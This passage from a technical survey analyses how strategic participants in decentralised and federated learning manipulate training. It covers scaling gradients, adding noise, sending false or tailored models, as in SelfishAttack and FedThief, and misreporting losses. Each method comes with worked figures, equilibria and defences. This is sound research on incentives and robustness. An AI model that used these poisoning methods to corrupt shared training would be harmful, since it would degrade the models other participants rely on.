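If the coalition had left and trained separately on CIFAR-10, it would have reached 50.5%, while the 14 outsiders, with more data between them, would have reached 57.8%. The attack therefore achieved both goals with the median and the trimmed mean. With plain averaging it achieved only the second, because the coalition reached 47.5%, less than it would have reached by leaving.

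Under plain averaging, the coalition needed only to cancel the benefit of averaging, which it did by setting γ = 0, as in the example with the 7. From the start of the attack, each outsider was in effect training alone, and its accuracy ended up close to that of an agent that had always trained alone. The outsiders reached 32.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 30.7% for training alone, 57.5% compared with 54.5% on FEMNIST, and 64.7% compared with 63.7% on Sent140.

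On CIFAR-10, the coalition always ended up with worse models than under truthful training. With the trimmed mean, it lost 4.7 points of its own accuracy and reduced the outsiders' accuracy by 16.0 points. If accuracy replaces loss in the reward R, this increases the coalition's reward when κ is below about 3.4. With plain averaging, the coalition lost 15.2 points and reduced the outsiders' accuracy by 30.1, which increases its reward when κ is below about 2. An agent that wanted only a good model would have stayed truthful in both cases. Sent140 was a partial exception, since with plain averaging and the trimmed mean the coalition did slightly better than under truthful training.

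In the tests, the coalition had a great deal of information because every agent exchanged models with every other. On the five-agent ring, agent 1 could still send agent 2 a false model, but it could not calculate exactly what agent 2's model would become without seeing agent 3's message.

Jia and colleagues suggest using cryptography to force each agent to send the same model to everyone. They expect this to weaken the attack without stopping it, because the coalition could still send one false model to all the outsiders. They also suggest having agents train inside secure hardware that certifies its own computations. That might prove a model came from the agreed training procedure, but an agent could presumably still feed the procedure false data.

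### Why the victims have to stay useful

In the one-round game, an agent can ruin its rivals' estimates without consequences, because it never needs anything from them again. Over many rounds, it receives the models it has damaged. When the coalition sent random numbers to outsiders who used plain averaging, it ruined their models. It then averaged those models into its own, and everyone's accuracy fell to about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

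A coalition could avoid this by ignoring what the outsiders send. Jia and colleagues tested this option with outsiders who used the trimmed mean:

| Attack | Models the coalition uses | Coalition | Outsiders | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrimAttack | Everyone's | 45.6 | 44.0 | 1.6 |
| TrimAttack | Its own only | 54.0 | 44.0 | 10.0 |
| SelfishAttack | Everyone's | 59.7 | 48.4 | 11.3 |
| SelfishAttack | Its own only | 54.0 | 48.4 | 5.7 |

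Under TrimAttack, the outsiders' models harmed the coalition, which gained 8.4 points by ignoring them. The coalition still gained 5.7 points from using them under SelfishAttack, even though they were much less accurate than its own. A coalition that cared only about its lead over the outsiders could do nearly as well with TrimAttack if it ignored their models. SelfishAttack's main advantage is that the coalition also ends up with a better model.

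The setting of γ matters for the same reason. With the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, raising γ from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the lead from 6.2 to 11.3 points. Raising it further reduced the lead, because the outsiders' models became so poor that they worsened the coalition's models too. With the median, the lead began to fall once γ passed 0.5.

The coalition also has to wait before it attacks, because if it starts too early, the outsiders never learn enough to be useful to it. Its members send honest updates at first and share their training losses with one another. They attack once the improvement in these losses over the last 50 rounds falls below a tenth of the largest improvement over any 50 rounds so far.

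With plain averaging, this timing made a large difference. When the members looked back over 30 rounds or fewer, they attacked sooner and the lead almost vanished. When they looked back over 50 or more, the lead was above 13 points. With a threshold of a twentieth or less instead of a tenth, the coalition waited so long that training ended before it attacked. With the median and the trimmed mean, the number of rounds the members looked back over hardly mattered.

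Later work found the same dependence in training with a server, where all agents receive one shared model. In *FedThief* (Zhang and Ye, 2025), each attacker sent false updates to the server while privately training another model with gradients that the attackers computed from their own data and shared with one another. Each attacker then combined the private model's predictions with those of models that tracked the damaged shared one. All 50 agents had data from the same distribution, so none had a reason to pull the shared model towards its own data.

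In one CIFAR-10 test with plain averaging, 40% of the agents were attackers, who designed their false updates to stay close to the honest ones. The shared model's accuracy fell from 61.3% to 38.8%, while the attackers' combined model reached 56.0%. Their private model alone reached 50.2%, so even the damaged shared training added almost 6 points to their accuracy.

The attackers still lost about 5 points compared with truthful training. A smaller group, with 20% attackers, lost 3.7 points for a much smaller lead of 2.7. On simple handwritten digits, where almost any model does well, the lead stayed below half a point under plain averaging. Corrupting updates therefore seems most attractive to a large coalition that is working on a hard task and cares a good deal about staying ahead.

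## The strategic agent as a formal model

The examples so far gave agents different powers and aims. Proving anything about strategic agents in general requires a model that specifies what an agent can do, what it wants and what it pays. Chen and Wang define such a model for decentralised SGD, and it is close to one that Chakarov and colleagues built for training with a server.

### Actions, rewards and payments

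In each round, a strategic agent computes its true stochastic gradient g and then uses this one instead:

g̃ = a·g + b·ξ

Here ξ is a random vector with mean zero and bounded variance. The agent chooses the scaling factor a ≥ 1 and the noise factor b, and can change both from round to round. The agent is truthful when a = 1 and b = 0. Any two zero-mean noise distributions with the same variance give the same theoretical results.

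The agent's reward rises as its own loss fᵢ, measured at its own final copy of the model, falls. Chen and Wang mention two common choices of reward, −fᵢ and 1/(1 + e^(−1/fᵢ)). The second is an S-shaped function that is close to 1 for a very small loss and levels off at 1/2 for a very large one. The proofs require the reward to change at a limited rate as the model changes. For squared losses, the S-shaped reward meets this condition, but −fᵢ meets it only if the model stays within a bounded range, because a squared loss gets steeper without limit.

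Chakarov and colleagues assume only this limit on the rate of change, so an agent's reward can depend on any agent's loss. It can be the average loss of a group of allies, or a weighted sum in which the agent gains when its rivals' losses rise. It can also include fixed costs or subsidies that don't depend on how training goes.

An agent's net utility is its reward minus all the payments it makes during training:

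Uᵢ = Rᵢ − Σₜ Pᵢ(t)

Plain decentralised SGD has no payments, so net utility equals reward. Once there are payments, the shape of the reward affects whether manipulation is worthwhile. In the five-agent example, agent 5 cuts its loss from 46.24 to 23.59 by tripling its gradient. This raises its reward by 22.65 if the reward is −fᵢ, but by only about 0.005 if it is the S-shaped reward. An extra payment of 1 would therefore deter agent 5 under the S-shaped reward but not under −fᵢ.

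### Three definitions

**δ-truthful.** An action is δ-truthful if the gradient it produces differs from the true one by at most δ on average. At x = 3.2, agent 5's exact gradient is −13.6, and with a = 1.1 it uses −14.96, so its action there is 1.36-truthful. (Strictly, the definition asks for the same bound at every possible model. No fixed a above 1 meets that with a squared loss, because the gradient has no upper limit. Chen and Wang's results bound the difference only at the models that training actually reaches.)

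A protocol is **ε-incentive compatible** if no agent can raise its expected net utility by more than ε by being untruthful while all the others are truthful. In the five-agent example without payments, agent 5's gain approaches 46.24 as *a* grows, so with the reward −fᵢ the plain algorithm is ε-incentive compatible only if ε is at least 46.24.

An **ε-Nash equilibrium** is any set of strategies, truthful or not, from which no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. In the noise game between five competitors in the previous section, an agent got −20.0 if nobody added noise and −16.2 if it alone did, so everyone being truthful was a 3.8-Nash equilibrium.

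If a protocol is ε-incentive compatible, it is an ε-Nash equilibrium for every agent to be truthful (Chen and Wang, Lemma 3). But there may be other equilibria. In the noise game, it was also an equilibrium, and an exact one, for all five agents to add noise, because an agent that stopped would lower its payoff from −33.3 to −36.2.

A small ε doesn't guarantee a small δ, either. Agent 4's loss under truthful training is only 0.04, so it can never gain more than that, but it could still triple its gradient to gain about 0.02.

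### Why the guarantee assumes truthful neighbours

The definition above, which the literature calls Bayesian incentive compatibility, requires only that truthfulness be nearly an agent's best choice when the others are truthful. A stronger guarantee would make truthfulness a dominant strategy, meaning an agent's best choice whatever the others do. In textbooks, "Bayesian" means that an agent averages over what it doesn't know about the other agents. Here the average is over random data and added noise, so the condition is closer to an ordinary Nash equilibrium than its name suggests.

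The difference matters once one agent misbehaves. If everyone else is truthful, any penalty above 0.04 stops agent 4 from manipulating. But if agent 5 triples its gradient, the model moves to 5.14 and agent 4's loss rises to 4.59. Agent 4 now has over a hundred times as much to gain, so the same penalty may no longer be enough.

Chen and Wang give two reasons for settling for the weaker, Bayesian form of truthfulness. First, they cite earlier results that dominant-strategy truthfulness is unattainable unless a central authority has access to every agent's true information. Second, payments can sum to zero over the agents under the Bayesian form, but generally cannot under the dominant-strategy form. Zhong and Angeli (2025), in *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks*, make truthfulness approximately a dominant strategy. Their design is consistent with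 the first reason, because the agents train without a server but a central authority then selects the final model and calculates the payments.

The choice is reasonable for a network with no centre, but it means the theory does not predict what agents will do once one of them has started to manipulate gradients.

### Agents that scale down

Chen and Wang exclude scaling factors below 1 because an agent that uses one typically loses influence over the model, which a rational agent would not want. In the one-sample example with equally noisy data, this is right, as the best factor was never below 1. It stops being right when an agent's own data are much worse than everyone else's. If agent i's sample has variance σᵢ² and the others' have variance σ², the same calculation gives

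a* = [σ² + N²D²/(N − 1)] / σᵢ²

Suppose agent 4's standard deviation is 20 and the others' is 10. Its best factor is then about 0.25, which lowers its expected squared error from 32.0 to 23.6. Chakarov and colleagues find something similar for agents that scale their samples. When everyone's data are equally poor, all of them scale down in equilibrium, although the action set in the same paper requires |a| to be at least 1. (That condition would also let an agent reverse its gradient, but the proofs assume a ≥ 1.)

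Leaving this case out does little harm. When agent 4 scales down its gradients, every other agent's error falls too, because the noisiest data now count for less. In long training with shrinking step sizes, the noise averages out, so even agent 4 no longer benefits from scaling down.

### Agents that do no work

Free-riding is a more serious omission. A free-rider skips its own gradient, which amounts to a = 0, and simply averages its neighbours' parameters. Chen and Wang reply that this always harms the free-rider, since its data no longer influence the model. With their reward that is true in the five-agent example, but the harm is very uneven. Without agent i, the model settles at the mean of the other four preferred values:

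| Agent | Preferred value | Loss if truthful | Loss if it skips its gradients | Cost of skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.24 | 16.00 | 5.76 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.84 | 7.56 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.44 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 10 | 46.24 | 72.25 | 26.01 |

Chen and Wang's reward omits the cost of the electricity, hardware and data needed to compute gradients. If that cost exceeds about 0.02 for agent 4, in the same units as its loss, the agent does better by free-riding than by computing gradients. Free-riding is therefore most attractive to the agents with the least reason to scale up their gradients.

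*Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) models effort as the number of examples an agent chooses to label. An agent's utility is 1 if the shared model is accurate enough on its own data, minus a cost for every example it labels. In one example, there are two agents and two kinds of case, and each agent mostly sees a different kind. Suppose the rare kind makes up 2% of each agent's data. If both agents label one example, they cover both kinds 96% of the time. If one agent labels nothing, the other has to label about 50 examples on average before it has seen both. This is an equilibrium as long as labelling that many is still worth it to the second agent, because the first gets an accurate model without labelling anything and the second cannot label fewer without risking an inaccurate one.

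Chen and Wang's action set includes a milder way to save effort, which is to compute each gradient from fewer examples. In *Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Cost-Sensitive and Strategic Agents* (2022), agents choose how many examples to use, and the server cannot check the number. Cutting the batch from 32 examples to 8 quadruples the gradient's variance. Like hiding data in the competitors' game, this amounts to adding noise, so a = 1 and b > 0.

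The action set includes this behaviour, but the reward omits the effort it saves, which is the agent's reason for doing it. If an agent can save effort worth at most s in this way, a protocol that is ε-incentive compatible by Chen and Wang's definition is only (ε + s)-incentive compatible when the reward includes effort. Complete free-riding has no such simple correction, because a = 0 is outside the action set. Chen and Wang's reply holds only when the effort of computing gradients is negligible compared with the value of the model.

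### A motive for adding noise

Chen and Wang explain the noise term b·ξ as a way to damage competitors' models, but the agent's reward depends only on its own loss. With the reward −fᵢ and squared losses, the agent would always choose b = 0, as the previous section showed.

Rewards that include rivals' losses, as in Chakarov and colleagues, give the agent the missing motive. Chen and Wang's theory could probably cover such rewards, because the key step in their proof limits how far one manipulated gradient can move all the agents' final copies of the model taken together. This limits the effect on rivals' losses as well as the agent's own.

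Chakarov and colleagues also suggest that an agent might add noise to protect its privacy. This is realistic, but the agent values privacy whatever the final model is, so a reward that depends only on the model cannot include that value.

The S-shaped reward can also give an agent that cares only about its own loss a reason to add noise, provided the step sizes are large enough for the noise to have a lasting effect. The reward is nearly flat for large losses, so an agent far from its preferred model gives up little reward if the model moves even further away, and it may prefer a gamble. For example, if the model ends at 3.2, agent 5's reward is 0.5054. If the model is equally likely to end at 1.2 or 5.2, the expected reward is 0.5070, even though the expected loss is higher.

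In Chen and Wang's experiments, more noise raised the manipulating agents' average net utility when there were no payments. The reward −fᵢ alone doesn't predict this. A gamble of this kind might explain it, or the noise may have helped the neural networks generalise, as it sometimes does.

### False parameters

An agent could also compute an honest gradient and then send its neighbours false parameters. Chen and Wang prove in Corollary 1 that any such manipulation corresponds to some alteration of the gradient. They trace the effect of the false parameters to a neighbour and back, and write the resulting change as part of the sender's next gradient.

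Suppose all five copies are at 3.2 and the step size is 0.01. Agent 1's true gradient is 6.4, so it should send 3.136. If it sends 3.0 instead, its neighbours receive the same value that an agent with a gradient of 20 would have sent, which is 3.125 times agent 1's true gradient. Any single value that agent 1 sends to everyone matches some gradient in this way.

That is not enough for the model, because the matching gradient may lie outside the action set. If agent 1 sends 3.3, for example, the matching gradient is −10, which has the wrong sign. Agent 1 may also keep a copy that differs from the one it sends. This affects its neighbours just as a false gradient would, but its own reward is different. In this way, an agent could add noise to what it sends and remove it from its own copy.

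The third and most damaging reason is that an agent can send different parameters to different neighbours. Agent 1 can send 3.0 to agent 2 and 3.3 to agent 5, and no single gradient produces both. The proof of Corollary 1 assumes that every neighbour receives the same false parameters, so it doesn't apply to SelfishAttack, in which the attackers send each outsider false models tailored to it.

Chen and Wang also argue that manipulating parameters has no clear strategic benefit. The SelfishAttack results mostly support this for an agent that wants only a good model, but not for one that also wants to outperform its rivals.

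### Changed mixing weights

An agent might instead change its averaging weights, giving its own parameters more weight and its neighbours' less. Chen and Wang reply that the agent would then learn less from others and so benefit less from collaborating. But the change also increases the agent's influence.

Suppose agent 5 halves the weight it gives each neighbour, from 0.3 to 0.15, and raises its own from 0.4 to 0.7, while its neighbours give it the same weight as before. With averaging alone, its starting value would count twice as much in the final consensus as any other agent's. Chen and Sayed's result on unequal influence implies that its gradient then counts twice as much too. With shrinking step sizes, the model settles at 4.33 instead of 3.2, and agent 5's loss falls from 46.24 to 32.1. Agent 5 would get exactly the same result by leaving the weights unchanged and setting a = 2.

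Chen and Wang's reply therefore fails in this example. This is only a limited problem for their model, because an agent that changes its weights sends the same parameters as one that makes a matching change to its gradient. If the model being trained has one parameter, the matching change multiplies the gradient by a factor that varies from round to round, which the action set allows. If it has many parameters, the matching change generally also alters the gradient's direction.

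### Changes of direction and strategies that vary

Chakarov and colleagues extend their results to some manipulations that change the gradient's direction. The agent may replace its true gradient g with a vector a times as long, provided that the vector's component along g is no shorter than g. The new vector can point up to 60° away from g when a = 2 and up to about 70° away when a = 3, but the angle is always less than 90°. The agent can therefore add a component perpendicular to g, but it cannot use less of its true gradient than an honest agent would.

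Two other extensions concern how the agent chooses a and b. It may choose them at random, but this adds little because the expected utility of a random choice is an average over the options and cannot exceed the best of them. It may also base them on the history of training, for example by scaling up only after the model has moved away from its optimum.

The proof for this second case assumes that *a* doesn't depend on the random error in the current gradient. But a real agent sees its gradient before deciding what to do with it, so it could triple the gradients that happen to strongly favour it and leave the rest unchanged. The proof doesn't cover this strategy.

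### Agents that misstate what they want

Zhong and Angeli instead model manipulation as a choice of loss function. Before training starts, each agent chooses a loss function, which may or may not be its true one, and then follows the algorithm faithfully with that function. A false function must meet the same conditions as a true one, including strong convexity, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. They note that such manipulation is very hard to detect.

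Scaling by a fixed factor is a special case, because a·g is the gradient of the function a·f. But an agent can do better by misreporting its optimum. If agent 5 reports a preferred value of 44 instead of 10, the mean of the five reported values becomes 10, and agent 5's loss falls to zero. The average loss over the network rises from 12.56 to 58.8.

No finite scaling factor achieves this. At x = 10 agent 5's true gradient is zero, so scaling leaves it at zero, whereas the false function's gradient there is −68, just enough to balance the other four agents' gradients. Chen and Wang describe their action set as, to their knowledge, the broadest that could raise an agent's utility for general objectives. Reporting the false function's gradient is not in that set, yet it serves agent 5 better than any action that is.

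To pick the number 44, agent 5 needs to know the sum of the other agents' preferred values. Without that knowledge, it could instead add a running total of its past gradients to each new one. As long as the model stayed below 10, the total would keep growing and push the model up, so with small enough steps the model would settle only where agent 5's gradient was zero.

Zhong and Angeli's model leaves out random noise and requires an agent to keep the same false function throughout training. The second limitation matters because switching can leave evidence. Suppose agent 5 uses its true gradient of −13.6 at x = 3.2 and then triples its gradient at x = 4, using −36. The gradient of a convex function of one variable never falls as x rises, so no convex function has both gradients. The central authority in Zhong and Angeli's model checks for such inconsistencies. Plain decentralised SGD has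 no such check, because neighbours never see one another's gradients.

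## What the network loses when one or many agents manipulate

When agent 5 tripled its gradients, the average loss in the five-agent network rose from 12.56 to 16.33. A higher average loss is the most obvious harm from manipulation, but losses can also shift from some agents to others, training can slow down or never settle, and the agents' copies of the model can end up further apart. These harms don't always occur together, and they depend a good deal on how many agents manipulate.

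### Who bears the loss

The effect on individual agents depends on who manipulates. With shrinking steps, the five-agent example gives:

| Who triples | Model | Average loss | Lowest loss | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.20 | 12.56 | 0.04 | 46.24 |
| Agent 5 | 5.14 | 16.33 | 4.59 | 26.45 |
| Agent 1 | 2.29 | 13.40 | 0.08 | 59.51 |

Agent 5's manipulation raises the average loss more than agent 1's does, but it also lowers the highest loss in the network, because agent 5 was the worst-off agent. The highest loss is smallest at x = 5, where agents 1 and 5 each have a loss of 25, and agent 5's manipulation brings the network close to that point. Agent 1's manipulation barely changes the average but adds 13 to the loss of an agent that was already doing badly, so a small rise in the network objective can hide a large increase in one agent's loss.

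Competitors who corrupt their updates usually reduce both their own accuracy and that of outsiders. In SelfishAttack, the coalition's accuracy on colour photographs fell, and the outsiders' accuracy fell much further.

### Several agents scaling at once

So far only one agent has scaled up its gradients. If every agent i uses its own factor aᵢ, the steps shrink and the noise averages out, the model settles at the weighted mean

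m̂ = Σᵢ aᵢmᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢ

Its distance from agent i's optimum is

mᵢ − m̂ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼ(mᵢ − mⱼ) / (aᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼ)

Agent i's own factor appears only in the denominator. Raising it always moves the model towards mᵢ and never past it, whatever the other agents do. If there is a cap on the factor agents are willing to use, each agent will use the cap, except one whose optimum sits at the weighted mean of the others' optima, which has nothing to gain or lose. If the cap is the same for everyone, the factors cancel and the model returns to 3.2.

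Suppose the cap is 3 and the agents start using it one after another:

| Who triples | Model | Average loss | Agent 5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.20 | 12.56 | 46.24 |
| 5 | 5.14 | 16.33 | 23.59 |
| 5 and 1 | 4.00 | 13.20 | 36.00 |
| 5, 1 and 2 | 3.45 | 12.62 | 42.84 |
| 5, 1, 2 and 3 | 3.23 | 12.56 | 45.82 |
| Everyone | 3.20 | 12.56 | 46.24 |

Each agent that joins the manipulation lowers its own loss. Agent 1 cuts its loss from 26.45 to 16, while agent 4, the last to join, cuts its loss by only about 0.01. Most of the damage to the network disappears when the second agent joins, because its manipulation pulls in the opposite direction from the first agent's. Agent 5 ends with exactly the same loss it started with.

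The same holds for any convex losses, not just squared distances. An agent never loses by raising its factor, by the same argument as for a single manipulator, and multiplying every local objective by the same number doesn't move the minimum of their sum. But without a cap there is no equilibrium, since each agent always wants a slightly larger factor than it has.

Harm to the final model therefore comes from unequal factors. The shift can be written as

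m̂ − m̄ = Cov(a, m) / ā

where ā is the average factor and Cov(a, m) is the covariance between the agents' factors and their preferred values. The average loss rises by the square of this shift. Large differences between factors do no harm if they have nothing to do with what the agents want. They do harm when the agents on one side of the mean scale up more than those on the other. That could easily happen, because some agents may be honest on principle or more afraid of being caught. If agents 1 to 4 stop at 3 and agent 5 goes to 10, the model settles at 5.36 and the average loss is 17.24. This is worse than when agent 5 tripled alone, even though all the others are now fighting back.

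### What equal factors cost

Multiplying every agent's gradients by the same number has the same effect as multiplying the step size by that number, so equal scaling is harmless only if the network can tolerate a larger step.

With shrinking steps, the price is time. The noise in the model is roughly proportional to the current step size, so when everyone triples, the step has to shrink to a third of its former size before the noise is back where it would have been. In their handwriting experiment, Chen and Wang use steps of 0.1/(t+1)^0.55. On that schedule, the network needs about seven times as many rounds to reach the same noise level, and 66 times as many if everyone scales by 10. A single manipulator slows training in this way too, though less. With five agents on the same schedule, agent 5 tripling alone makes it take about three times as many rounds. (Early in training, before noise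 is the main source of error, larger steps can speed things up instead.)

With a fixed step size, the agents' copies also drift further apart. The next table uses exact gradients and a step size of 0.1. Its last column shows the average result of evaluating each agent's copy on all agents' data.

| Who triples | Mean of the copies | Lowest and highest copy | Average network objective |
|---|---|---|---|
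| Nobody | 3.20 | 2.25 and 4.84 | 13.41 |
| Agent 5 | 4.36 | 2.91 and 7.11 | 16.13 |
| Everyone | 3.20 | 1.58 and 6.42 | 15.65 |

When every agent triples its gradient, the mean returns to 3.2, but the network objective recovers very little because disagreement between the copies replaces the bias. Choi (2023) notes in *A tight bound on the stepsize of the decentralized gradient descent* that, with a constant step, the bound on the copies' distance from the optimum is proportional to the step. When every agent scales its gradient, the bound therefore grows by the same factor.

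Whether disagreement is bad for the agents themselves depends on the noise. With exact gradients, most of them like it, since each copy sits closer to its owner's optimum. With noisy gradients, they lose what they joined the network for, which was help in averaging out the noise. Take a step size of 0.01 and samples with a standard deviation of 10, and measure each agent's expected loss on its own copy:

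| Agent | Everyone truthful | Everyone scales by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.07 | 12.91 |
| 2 | 4.49 | 7.41 |
| 3 | 1.51 | 6.31 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 6.17 |
| 5 | 43.57 | 32.52 |
| Average | 11.99 | 13.06 |

Four of the five agents are worse off. Agent 5 gains because its preferences are so unusual that a looser network suits it, even with much more noise. Agent 4's loss is about twenty times what it was. It could more than halve that loss by returning to a factor of 1 while the others kept manipulating, because most of the noise in its copy of the model is its own. So once noise matters, some agents will keep their factors below the cap, which makes the factors unequal again and moves the model's mean away from 3.2.

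### When everyone scaling makes training diverge

A large enough common factor stops training from settling at all. With a step size of 0.1 and exact gradients, the update for the five copies together is

x(t+1) = (W − 0.2a·I) x(t) + 0.2a·m

where I is the identity matrix, and x and m now list the five copies and the five preferred values. Subtracting 0.2a·I lowers every eigenvalue of W by 0.2a. The copies settle only if all the resulting eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1.

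| Everyone's factor | Mean of the copies | Smooth disagreement | Jagged disagreement | Lowest and highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.385 | −0.285 | 2.25 and 4.84 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.015 | −0.685 | 1.58 and 6.42 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.215 | −0.885 | 1.43 and 6.88 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.415 | −1.085 | never settle |

The three middle columns give the number by which each kind of error is multiplied every round. Tripling the gradients is stable and slightly faster than being truthful, because the slowest error shrinks by 31% a round instead of 20%. At a factor of about 4.57, the jagged pattern's eigenvalue falls below −1. Beyond that, each agent overshoots its own optimum by more every round, and averaging with neighbours who are overshooting in the other direction increases the overshoot.

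With a factor of 5 and all five copies starting at 0, every agent jumps to its own optimum in the first round. This puts the mean of the copies at exactly 3.2, the ideal value, and it stays there. But the jagged disagreement between the copies changes sign and grows by 8.5% each round. After 50 rounds the copies range from about −91 to 87, so no agent has a usable model.

On this ring, a lone manipulator must scale its gradients by about 6.2 before training diverges. A group can make training diverge with less exaggeration from each agent. When every agent scales, divergence begins at 4.57, exactly the factor given by the step-size limit that Yuan and colleagues proved. That limit is conservative for a lone manipulator.

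Shrinking the step size eventually removes the instability, but the computation can fail first. With a step size of 0.1/(t+1)^0.55, if every agent scales its gradients by 10, the jagged disagreement grows for four rounds, by a factor of less than four, and then dies away. If every agent scales by 100, it grows for more than 270 rounds, by a factor of roughly 10⁶⁰. Single-precision arithmetic can't hold numbers above about 10³⁸, so the computation would overflow long before the steps became small enough to restore stability.

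Agents who understood this would have a reason to limit their manipulation, since divergence ruins their own copies of the model too. But each agent's safe limit depends on what the others are doing, and in plain decentralised SGD an agent has no reliable way to find that out.

### An equilibrium in which everyone exaggerates

Chakarov and colleagues also analyse their one-round game when every client scales its sample by a factor c of its own choosing before the server averages the samples. The exaggerations don't cancel. The N clients' means vary around a common mean with variance V_h, and the common mean is itself drawn at random with mean zero and variance V₀. Each client's sample has noise variance σ².

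The best factor for one client depends on everybody else's. When the clients' data are equally noisy, the only Nash equilibrium has them all use

c = (V₀ + V_h) / (V₀ + (V_h + σ²)/N)

The numerator is the variance of a single client's mean, and the denominator is the variance of the average that truthful clients would produce. Averaging evens out the differences between clients, so the truthful average tends to be less extreme than any one client's mean. Each client inflates its own message to correct for this, and because they all do so, the average overshoots.

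With V₀ = 100, V_h = 25 and σ² = 100, the expected squared errors are:

| Clients | Equilibrium factor c | Error if all are truthful | Error in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 20 | 1.18 | 28.8 | 33.8 |
| 100 | 1.23 | 25.8 | 31.8 |
| Very many | 1.25 | 25.0 | 31.3 |

With five clients, the noise happens to exactly cancel the incentive to manipulate. In larger groups, every client has a higher error at equilibrium than if all had been truthful, and none can do better by changing its own factor alone. As the number of clients tends to infinity, the equilibrium error exceeds the truthful one by V_h²/V₀, which is positive whenever the clients' means differ.

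With many clients, the equilibrium is worse than truthfulness at any level of heterogeneity. Chakarov and colleagues conclude that this happens only when heterogeneity is high, because their formula for the truthful error omits a factor of 1/N in one term. As a result, part of that error does not vanish as more clients join, and truthfulness looks worse than it is. Setting every c to 1 in their own general expression gives the corrected figures above, which strengthen their case.

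Strategic behaviour can also reduce the error in this game. With five clients and σ² = 400, c falls to 0.68 and the error drops from 100 to about 68, because the clients shrink their very noisy samples towards zero. When all the clients want to estimate the same mean but some have better data, their interests don't conflict, and the equilibrium factors are the weights of the best possible estimate. A server that enforced equal weights would then produce a worse estimate.

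The result doesn't carry over directly to decentralised SGD because the game, like the version with a single manipulator, describes only one training step. When every agent exaggerates, the step is too long, and later steps have to undo the overshoot.

### What happens in neural networks

None of these calculations covers neural networks, whose losses aren't convex, but two sets of experiments test manipulation on them. Both also test payments meant to discourage manipulation, and their runs without payments show its effect when nothing discourages it.

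| | Chen and Wang | Chakarov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Five agents in a ring | Three clients and a server |
| Manipulators | Two | One |
| Tasks | Handwriting, Shakespeare | Handwriting, Shakespeare, tweets |
| Manipulator's utility | 10 runs | 10 runs |
| Training loss and test accuracy | 3 runs | Not compared |

Chen and Wang used the same ring as the examples here, with weights of 0.3. In the first task, a small image-recognition network learned to classify handwritten characters from FEMNIST. They divided the data among the agents using a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5, a standard way to give each agent a different mixture of characters. In the second task, a text model with two layers of 256 units learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays from about four million sequences. They picked two of the five agents at random as the manipulators.

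One test varied the manipulators' scaling factor with no added noise, and another varied the noise factor with no scaling. Increasing either factor raised the manipulators' average utility. In a third test, the manipulators chose both factors to maximise their net utility. On both tasks, training loss was higher and test accuracy lower than with truthful training. The paper presents these results as curves, which match the theory in direction.

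However, the manipulators' average loss can fall even when one of them does worse. If agents 1 and 5 in the five-agent example both triple their gradients, their average loss falls from 28.24 to 26. Agent 5 gains, but agent 1's loss rises from 10.24 to 16, so it would have done better if both had stayed truthful. For convex losses, two agents that scale up by the same factor never raise their average loss. The rise in average utility is therefore expected, and is weaker evidence than it seems that each manipulator benefited.

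It is also hard to tell how much of the damage came from scaling and how much from noise, because the manipulators could use both in the test that measured loss and accuracy. The distinction matters because smaller steps or more rounds can reduce the effect of noise, but if scaling has moved the model towards the manipulators' data, better averaging won't move it back.

Chakarov and colleagues built their three clients by merging the data of many real writers, Twitter users or Shakespearean characters into three equal groups. The manipulator used the same factor throughout. The handwriting runs lasted 10,650 steps and the others 3,550, all with a constant step size of 0.06. Scaling up helped the manipulator on handwriting and Shakespeare, but only marginally on tweets. The tweet model was a small classifier on top of a language model that stayed frozen during training. This may have limited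 how much the clients' preferred models differed, but the experiments don't test this.

The gain was also smaller when the server took the median of the three gradients for each parameter instead of the mean. When two of the three clients are truthful, the median always lies between their two values, however large the third client's value is. Federated averaging, in which clients train for a while on their own data before the server averages their models, did not reduce the gain in the same way.

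These curves track the manipulator's utility, so they are better evidence of the motive to manipulate than of the harm. Part of the gain may also come from faster training for every client. When one client in three triples its gradients, the average gradient gets longer as well as changing direction, and the extra length could speed up training if the learning rate of 0.06 was a little too small for the number of steps available. A run in which all three clients scaled their gradients by the same amount would separate the two effects. Faster training can't fully explain Chen and Wang's result, though, because it would have lowered the training loss, which rose.

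### How far the experiments reach

In networks of only five agents or three clients, each manipulator is unusually powerful. For squared losses, a client that triples its gradients holds 60% of the total weight in a network of three clients, but about 3% in a network of a hundred.

A large network may also have many manipulators, and the harm they do depends on whether they want similar things. If two of the five agents in the example, chosen at random, triple their gradients, the average loss rises by a mean of 0.93 over the ten possible pairs. If 40 random agents in a network of 100 do the same, with the same spread of preferences, the expected rise is only 0.04, because their pulls mostly cancel. If those 40 all want the model to move the same way, their pulls add up. The manipulators in the experiments were chosen without regard to their preferences, so the results probably overstate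 the harm that manipulators with differing preferences would do in a large network, and they don't show how much harm an organised group could do.

Three runs are also few for measuring the damage, because they can cover at most three of the ten possible pairs of manipulators among five agents. The damage depends on the pair. In the worked example, the rise in average loss ranges from 0.10 when agents 3 and 4 triple to 2.15 when agents 4 and 5 do.

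## How a strategic agent differs from a Byzantine one

A false gradient does the same damage whatever the agent's motive. If someone mistakenly sets agent 5's step size to three times the right value, the other four agents lose exactly as much as when agent 5 triples its gradients for gain. A penalty might stop deliberate tripling, but it would do little about the mistake. Most research on unreliable agents ignores motive and uses the Byzantine model, which assumes that a limited number of agents may behave in the worst possible way.

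### The Byzantine model

The Byzantine model comes from work on computers with faulty parts. Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that a system of three processors can't tolerate a faulty one that sends inconsistent information to the other two, although people had generally assumed it could. They named the problem two years later in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*.

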